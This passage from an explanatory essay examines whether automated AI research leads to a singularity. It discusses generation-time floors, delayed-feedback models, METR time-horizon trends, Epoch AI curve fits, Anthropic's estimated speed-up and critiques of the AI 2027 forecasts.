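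Even a perfect run of 10%, 13%, 20% and 40% would not establish that a singularity is coming. Ord points out that both the integral test and the condition on generation times depend on the whole future path. Fast growth over one range can stop, and slow growth can be made up for later. In the Solomonoff example, an observer with perfect data for the first 45 months could not tell whether there was a floor. Ord considers a growth exponent above 1 to be some evidence for an explosion, but we should also ask how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can still fall.

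### Ord's phases and the ceilings above them

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. AI can contribute to its own improvement through loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better training method takes months. A model can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that feeds it instructions and gives it tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so if the model inside it stays the same, the gains from rewriting the scaffold soon run out.

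If generation times do reach a floor, and each round still improves AI by about the same percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through these phases:

0. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI does more and more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is superexponential.
2. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
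3. AI approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S.

Suppose that in phase 1 a round at first takes 6 months, every round improves AI by 20%, and every round is 10% shorter than the last. The results lie on a hyperbola with p of about 1.6 that goes to infinity at month 60. If the floor is one month, the hyperbola fits perfectly for 17 rounds, which take 50 months and improve AI 22-fold. From then on, AI improves by 20% a month. A forecaster who relied on the hyperbola would have been right for more than four years, but at month 60, AI would be about 137 times as good as at the start instead of infinitely better.

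Phase 3 could begin at very different heights, because several ceilings might apply:

- An ideal reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games from a bad enough position, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- More computing power might always allow more intelligence, but the solar system has only one star to power it.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program.
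- Training data may lack information about some fields, particularly knowledge that people don't put into words.
- The AI system that starts the process may have flaws that stop it sooner.

Ord adds the list because people often assume that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and picture the result as practically all-knowing. An explosion that stopped at the limits of neural networks would produce a less capable system, perhaps with different strengths from a system produced by another explosion.

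### A fixed delay, and a date that becomes a distribution

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by changing the continuous model directly. In their version, a better method adds to research only after a delay D, the time a company needs to deploy it. The size of the AI workforce therefore depends on how good the software was D months ago:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1-β) × (kA(t - D))^λ

During the next D months, the workforce depends entirely on software that already exists, so the workforce is finite and can make only finite progress. The same is true of every later period of D months. A therefore never becomes infinite, however large the returns to research are.

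Growth is still extremely fast. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially, as it does in the A log A equation. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had doubled 50 times would have doubled 100 times about half a year later. This is faster than the steady exponential in the Solomonoff example, where each round brings exactly one doubling, because a growing workforce achieves more in every round. The proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay, so it would not apply if some improvements took effect at once.

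Without a delay, growth again reaches a singularity. Li and colleagues find that when improvements arrive at random times, the uncertainty about the singularity's date depends on how large each improvement is. The table uses the same returns to research and starting pace as the 16.7-month example. Its last two columns show when an observer could first distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, and how much time would then remain on average before the singularity.

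| Size of each improvement | Mean date of singularity | 90% range | Chance within 12 months | Acceleration detectable | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | month 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero | month 6.6 | 10.1 months |
| Doubling | month 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% | month 17.3 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | month 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% | month 24.9 | 8 days |

With 1% steps, long and short gaps between improvements average out, and the date is almost as definite as in the smooth model. The observer needs 130 improvements to detect the acceleration, and by then research is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. With doublings, the observer needs only nine improvements, but the ninth arrives on average in month 17.3, when research is already 11 times as fast as at the start. The time remaining then has a 90% range of about 0.9 to 2.8 months.

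These figures assume an unrealistically well-informed observer, who knows the starting pace and the exact rate of acceleration to look for, and sees every improvement as it happens. People watching AI companies see only papers, products and occasional disclosures, though they could also look at evidence the model leaves out, such as how much research the companies have automated. Li and colleagues describe all these numbers as illustrations of their theorems, not forecasts of AI development. Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, and the warning time ranges from ten months to about a week depending on that size.

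With doublings, the standard deviation of the remaining time stays at 37% of its average as the date approaches, whether that average is a year or a day. Someone who needs 12 months to prepare, and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, has to start while a doubling still takes at least 5.6 months on average. The example begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so on those assumptions even starting on the first day gives less than a 95% chance.

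A company could also deliberately prevent the singularity by moving AI researchers to other work. Li and colleagues calculate that moving a constant share only delays it. To prevent it, the share has to rise with capability, reaching 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Growth is then exponential. They warn against relying on this for safety. In one of their examples, oversight falls further and further behind capability even though almost the entire workforce ends up on other work, including overseeing AI.

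### Can a company keep shortening the rounds?

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considered the length of training runs more than a year before Ord's paper. It estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of a training run. It can do that by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Progress still accelerates, but it takes six doublings instead of five to become twice as fast, which is about 20% longer.

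Retraining causes a longer delay if automation comes suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, the level of software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining, after 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and after 16 months if it takes 100 days. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no retraining.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks three-month training runs rule out acceleration. It doesn't establish that there will be a singularity, because it assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter without limit. Halving the time requires splitting the work among more processors at once, and Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if the work can't be split that way. If a run can never take less than a day, the theorem applies and there is no singularity.

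Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a similar argument. Once AI is better at research than human experts, it can no longer learn from better researchers and has to produce superior training data itself. Forethought expects this to slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step would have been shorter than the one before, it will still be shorter when every step takes 50% longer.

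Solomonoff's doublings show when this reasoning works. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the times become 3 years, 18 months, 9 months and so on, and the singularity moves from year 4 to year 6. But if every doubling takes one extra month, there is no singularity, because infinitely many extra months add up to infinite time. An obstacle therefore delays the singularity if it lengthens every doubling by the same proportion, but prevents it if it adds a fixed amount of time to each one. Thinking about a problem is probably the first kind of obstacle, since faster AI thinks faster. Waiting for a factory, a clinical trial or a safety review looks more like the second.

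### Overlapping loops

AI companies start each round of development before the last one ends. While one model trains, researchers test ideas for its successor and improve the tools around its predecessor. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also points out that many parts of AI development, not only software, could form feedback loops. A single generation time may therefore be a crude description of this process.

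Overlapping rounds of work make improvements arrive more often, but they don't remove the delay before one improvement can contribute to another. If ten teams each take three months per round and start at different times, an improvement arrives about every nine days, but each team builds only on what was available when its round began. The delayed model of Li and colleagues, in which improvements arrive continuously and each takes effect D months later, is an extreme case of overlap, and it has no singularity either.

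A mixture of fast and slow loops is harder to judge. A fast loop escapes the delays of the slower ones only if it can keep improving AI without their help, and Ord, in discussing scaffolds, doubts that the fastest loops can. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study loops that reinforce one another across research sectors and through the economy. In their simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. If progress in that world came in rounds, a true singularity would need at least one self-sustaining chain of improvements in which the time per round shrinks towards zero. Even without such a chain, the loops together may produce very fast growth, as they do in the simulation.

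### A low floor and a large finite rise

The floor might be too low to matter much. Ord's theorem doesn't determine whether it is a year, a week or a second. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (May 2026) reported that design cycles were getting shorter while people were still involved. That fits the beginning of phase 1, but doesn't indicate how long the phase will last. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two most time-consuming kinds of training. Those figures would show whether the rounds are getting shorter, and if they levelled off, that would be early evidence of a floor.

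The more each round achieves, the higher the floor can be without delaying progress. In Solomonoff's example, a thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings and the tenth lasts 34 hours, so the improvement stays on schedule only if the floor is 34 hours or less. If each round instead quadrupled performance while the times still halved, five rounds would be enough and the fifth would last six weeks, which is a far more plausible floor.

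A thousandfold improvement would transform AI whether or not the curve went on to reach infinity, and the improvement can continue after the floor takes over. With the 3-month floor, computers become a thousand times as fast in month 63 instead of month 48. With a one-year floor, this would take 11 years, compared with 20 years at the original pace. The height of the floor therefore matters a great deal to anyone planning for fast progress, whereas the existence of a floor determines only whether the curve reaches infinity.

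Ord's argument therefore gives only limited support to people who doubt that AI progress will be explosive. It removes the infinity from the usual models and weakens the case for extending a hyperbola up to t*, but it doesn't show that phase 1 will be short or that phase 2 will be slow. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably".

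He also thinks progress could be dangerous without any superexponential growth. Suppose automation makes AI research ten times as fast, so that the curve A(t) becomes A(10t). Exponential growth would still be exponential, but each year would bring what is now a decade of progress. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond unless their own work sped up too. A company three months behind the leader would be as far behind as one that trails by two and a half years today, which could make it much harder to catch up.

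## Which curve the AI record fits

Four curves could describe the same measurements of AI progress: steady exponential growth, exponential growth with an abrupt change in rate, hyperbolic growth, and the early part of an S-curve. The main evidence is METR's record of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes successfully half the time.

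When METR published its first estimates in March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. Doubling every 7 months would have produced a horizon of only about 7 hours by then. The original exponential is too slow, and the dispute is about which curve should replace it.

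### How the doubling time fell

METR has published several doubling times, which cover different periods and sets of tasks.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 6.5 months |
| January 2026 | 2023 to late 2025 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | 2024 to late 2025 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | latest trend, with harder tasks | 3.6 months |

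The three figures from January 2026 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and differ only in where METR started counting. They show that horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than over the whole period since 2019. A hyperbola requires growth to keep speeding up, but the November figure is longer than 2.9 months, so the table contains no sign that this happened in 2026. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

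The change looked gradual in August 2025, when ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much larger training runs might bring a sudden leap, perhaps to a horizon of 8 hours by then, but he saw no very large jumps.

### How the tasks affect the curve

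In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

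METR's data is weakest for long tasks. The enlarged set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The whole interval is above the 3 hours that the original trend gives for that month, but it is too wide to show how fast horizons were growing.

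Such a measurement can be very misleading. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had got halfway to 24 hours within weeks. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so her January forecast was nearly right.

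The estimated horizons also depend on the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, which is equivalent to little more than a month of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the line on a logarithmic chart would shift without changing its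 slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those times too short and lead METR to underestimate the growth.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, worked out how hard tasks of each length are for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the scale. This unevenness can't explain the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours, because difficulty increases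 steadily with length above 30 minutes.

METR's latest tasks include some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour time horizon applies to tasks whose answers can be checked, and progress on judgement could follow a different curve.

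### The date depends on which years you compare

On a hyperbola, the doubling time is

doubling time = 0.693 × (p - 1) × (t* - t)

so it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. If it fell from 7 months to 3.6 in the 20 months between March 2025 and November 2026, it is falling by 0.17 months per month. It will reach zero about 21 months later, in August 2028.

But the 7 months is an average over six years, and nobody knows when the doubling time dropped below that. The projected wait until it reaches zero is proportional to how long the fall took. If the fall took 40 months, the doubling time reaches zero about 42 months after November 2026, in May 2030.

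METR's figures from January 2026 give even less consistent dates, though they all come from a single set of measurements. Suppose we treat each average as the doubling time in the middle of its period. A line through the averages for the periods starting in 2019 and 2023 reaches zero in April 2028. A line through those starting in 2019 and 2024 reaches zero in December 2026, and a line through those starting in 2023 and 2024 does so around New Year 2026, four weeks before METR published the figures.

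A kink explains the fall equally well. If horizons doubled every 7 months until September 2025 and every 3.6 months from then on, they would have grown from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. The hyperbola with the 20-month fall gives 15 hours, and the one with the 40-month fall gives 23. The kink matches best, but I chose its date to produce the match, and all three are well within the uncertainty of a single horizon.

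The next table starts all three curves at 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Date | Exponential after a kink | Hyperbola, infinite in May 2030 | Hyperbola, infinite in August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 86 hours | 94 hours | 105 hours |
| November 2027 | 270 hours | 410 hours | 820 hours |
| May 2028 | 860 hours | 2,500 hours | 62,000 hours |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours | 25,000 hours | infinite |

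In May 2027 the highest of the three curves will be only 22% above the lowest. METR is unlikely to be able to tell them apart before 2028 unless it can measure long tasks much more accurately. By then, all three give horizons longer than a month of full-time work, and the measure itself becomes doubtful for tasks that long. METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require people to work together. It warns that different reasonable ways of extending the task set could produce quite different trends.

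Exponential forecasts are fragile too, though they don't become infinite, because they depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends a 7-month doubling time to 2030 and concludes that AI will be about 200 times as capable as GPT-5. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives about 30,000 times. The paper also treats a horizon 200 times as long as 200 times the capability, which is a choice about how to measure capability.

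### Evidence for a kink

The most careful comparison of curves so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which uses four measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The others are the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On scales like these, exponential growth in the underlying ability appears as a straight line, as it does with Elo ratings in chess.

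Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and tested how well they predicted the following six months, which is a harder test than fitting past data. It then added the next observation and repeated the process.

Two separate straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, did best on three of the four measures. Developers train reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024, to work through a problem in many steps before answering. These models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so their introduction is a plausible cause of the jump and the change in slope. On any single measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

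WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for those conditions. Its record also covers only about a year of models released before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

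Epoch AI included a hyperbola among its eight curves but fitted it to the logarithm of the time horizon. That implies much more extreme growth than a hyperbola in the horizon itself, because the logarithm of an ordinary hyperbola goes to infinity far more slowly than the hyperbola does. None of the eight curves represents ordinary hyperbolic growth in the horizon, so the comparison supports a kink but doesn't rule out the simplest singularity model.

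### Did Anthropic speed up again?

Epoch AI published its comparison in April 2026. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a further change, concluding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models.

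The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI (AECI). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

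We can fit a hyperbola to this change as well. If AECI is roughly the logarithm of an underlying capability, its slope is that capability's growth rate. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before t*. The midpoints of the two periods are about 16 months apart, and a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate over that time implies a singularity about 18 months after the later midpoint.

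| Increase in speed | Where the figure comes from | Implied t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | lowest of METR's alternative analyses | August 2039 |
| 1.4 times | models from all developers | August 2029 |
| 1.5 times | bottom of the 95% interval | December 2028 |
| 1.9 times | main estimate | October 2027 |
| 2.8 times | top of the 95% interval | January 2027 |

METR's estimate is good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but these dates are more than twelve years apart.

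A kink fits the Anthropic data too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and gets quite a good match from a single jump when Mythos, a new and larger family of models, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. The evidence therefore favours a change of slope over a jump alone, but it doesn't show that the slope is still increasing.

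If reasoning models caused one kink in 2024 and something else caused another in late 2025, the kinked exponential starts to look like an approximation of smooth acceleration. Its defenders can add a kink whenever growth speeds up, just as defenders of joined S-curves can add another S-curve. But if no new technique arrives, growth on a kinked exponential continues at its latest rate, while growth on a hyperbola still speeds up.

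#### What caused the change

The cause matters because a one-off improvement in training would produce a kink in the curve, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could produce continuing acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI's help with most of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because of Anthropic's redactions.

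Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubled pace to how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only software sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three.
2. Better software requires both researchers' work and experiments. If each counts equally and the number of experiments didn't increase, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
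3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up now needs to be larger still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since both figures are rough and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

Cotra then considers what happens if the effect compounds. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her third step also shows how a loop could stall. AI has to help more and more just to maintain the doubled pace, and its help has to improve even faster for the pace to rise.

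Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions people drew from METR's estimate. He became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The doubled pace rules out the view that a lack of computing power prevents any large speed-up. But experiments could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the more plausible version of that view. His distinction seems right to me, because hyperbolic growth depends on how the loop continues, and a doubling with people still involved is evidence only about its beginning.

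### The plateau forecast for 2026

The strongest claim for an S-curve came in February 2026 from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The newest of them, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, dates from November 2025. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing. METR had also tried an S-curve but found an inflection point far in the future.

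The logistic curve scored so well partly because of how the paper measured errors. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same at two minutes as at two hours. The paper instead used squared errors in minutes. The logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. An error of 5 minutes is small for GPT-5, whose horizon was more than two hours, but it is larger than GPT-4's entire horizon in METR's revised data. The score therefore depends mostly on a handful of models from late 2024 onwards, and very little on how well the curves fit earlier models.

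The logistic curve is halfway up around June 2025, when the best models had horizons of a little over an hour and a half, so it implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. Opus 4.5, released a few days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours on METR's old tasks, although the margin of error was large. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even its lower bound is above the ceiling. By November the figure was 27 hours. Changes in METR's tasks can't plausibly explain a gap this large, so the simple logistic curve has failed.

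The paper also proposed a more elaborate model in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In the fitted model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

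The paper proves that multiplying several S-curves can produce a long period that looks exponential. Before any of the curves bends, their growth rates add up. Then they flatten one after another, and total growth slows in stages until the last one levels off and progress stops, unless there is another breakthrough. This is a reasonable explanation of how separate inventions could keep a trend going, but it implies that doubling times get longer, and METR's have become shorter.

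METR's exponential predicted a horizon of about five hours for July 2026. The elaborate model stayed close to it until then, so both were too low before they separated. The paper had presented its forecast as a plausible alternative to METR's, not a refutation, noting that its models had more adjustable constants and had been tested only on the data used to fit them. It also said that a new breakthrough could restart growth. A defender could argue that 2026 brought one, but companies introduce something new every few months, which makes it hard to use a forecast that growth will plateau unless something new comes along.

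These results count against a plateau in 2026, but they are compatible with an S-curve that has a much higher ceiling. Evidence about such a ceiling would have to come from sources other than the curve, such as training costs or the supply of problems with checkable answers.

### Five measures and one date

Also in February 2026, the programmer Cam Pedersen published an essay called *The Singularity Will Occur on a Tuesday*. He fitted hyperbolas to five measures: scores on a general-knowledge benchmark, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written with an AI assistant, and the number of papers on the research archive arXiv that mention "emergent" behaviour in AI. The resulting date for the singularity was Tuesday, 18 July 2034.

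Of the five measures, only the number of papers curved towards a singularity. The other four fitted a straight line about as well as a hyperbola, and for such data the fitting procedure can always improve the match by moving t* further into the future. Those four therefore give no date for a singularity, and the 2034 date comes only from the number of papers.

Paper counts measure how much researchers write about AI and which words are fashionable. They can rise because more people join the field or because AI makes papers quicker to write, even if AI is improving at the same rate as before. Pedersen made a similar point when he interpreted the result as a singularity in people's attention to AI. His half-joking essay is a useful warning about composite forecasts. When a forecast combines several measures into one date, it is worth checking whether the date still holds when each measure is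 left out.

### AI 2027: each doubling 10% shorter

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes how automated research could lead to superintelligence within a few years. One of the models behind it extends METR's time horizons until AI can do the work of the best programmers. In the version that attracted most criticism, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, all of them together take

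D + 0.9D + 0.81D + ... = D/(1 - 0.9) = 10D

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that is 45 months. This is hyperbolic growth with p of about 1.15. The model didn't rely on it entirely. Its authors gave a little under half of the probability to this curve and most of the rest to an exponential.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast date. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings to reach the target. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one less, all ten take 29 months. If today's horizon were a million times shorter, AI would need 20 more doublings but would reach the target only 14 months later, after 43 months. With exponential growth, where every doubling takes 4.5 months, the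 extra 20 would take seven and a half years. The forecast date therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the doubling times are assumed to shrink.

titotal also objected that the curve didn't match the past. We can repeat that test with the latest data. If the most recent doubling took 3.6 months and each earlier one took about 11% longer than the one after it, then AI would have had GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds in 2015. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019. A defender can reply that doublings started to shrink only recently, but then the long record of horizons can't be the source of the 10%.

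Another complaint was that growth sped up even in the exponential version, because the model separately assumed that AI would accelerate research. Readers who took that version to represent steady growth were mistaken.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, accepted several of the criticisms and made corrections that moved its dates later. He still defended the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. He argued that an AI able to do everything a skilled person can, over any length of time, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must become infinite at some date, and it must grow faster than any exponential before then. He also argued that the skills needed for one-month and two-month projects differ less than those needed for one-day and two-day projects.

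The argument from definition is sound as far as it goes, but the infinity comes from the scale, as it does with perfect reliability, and slow, steady improvement could reach it. The argument also gives no reason to choose 10%. At 5%, the total time is twenty times that of the first doubling, and at 20% it is five times. titotal's objection to the 10% figure therefore stands even if the reply about the curve's shape is correct.

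Soon afterwards, the data seemed to support the critics. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% success, while the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of 2025. He took this as strong evidence against the curve.

By late 2026 the comparison depended on what people measured. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate for Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data on the work that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At 80% success, the horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those he derives for either company. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. Real assignments are messier than METR's tasks, so shorter horizons are unsurprising.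 The slower growth is a stronger objection, though four months is a short period for comparing trends.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

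The new forecasts are based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. They therefore depend on how large that speed-up is and whether it continues, rather than on each doubling taking 10% less time.
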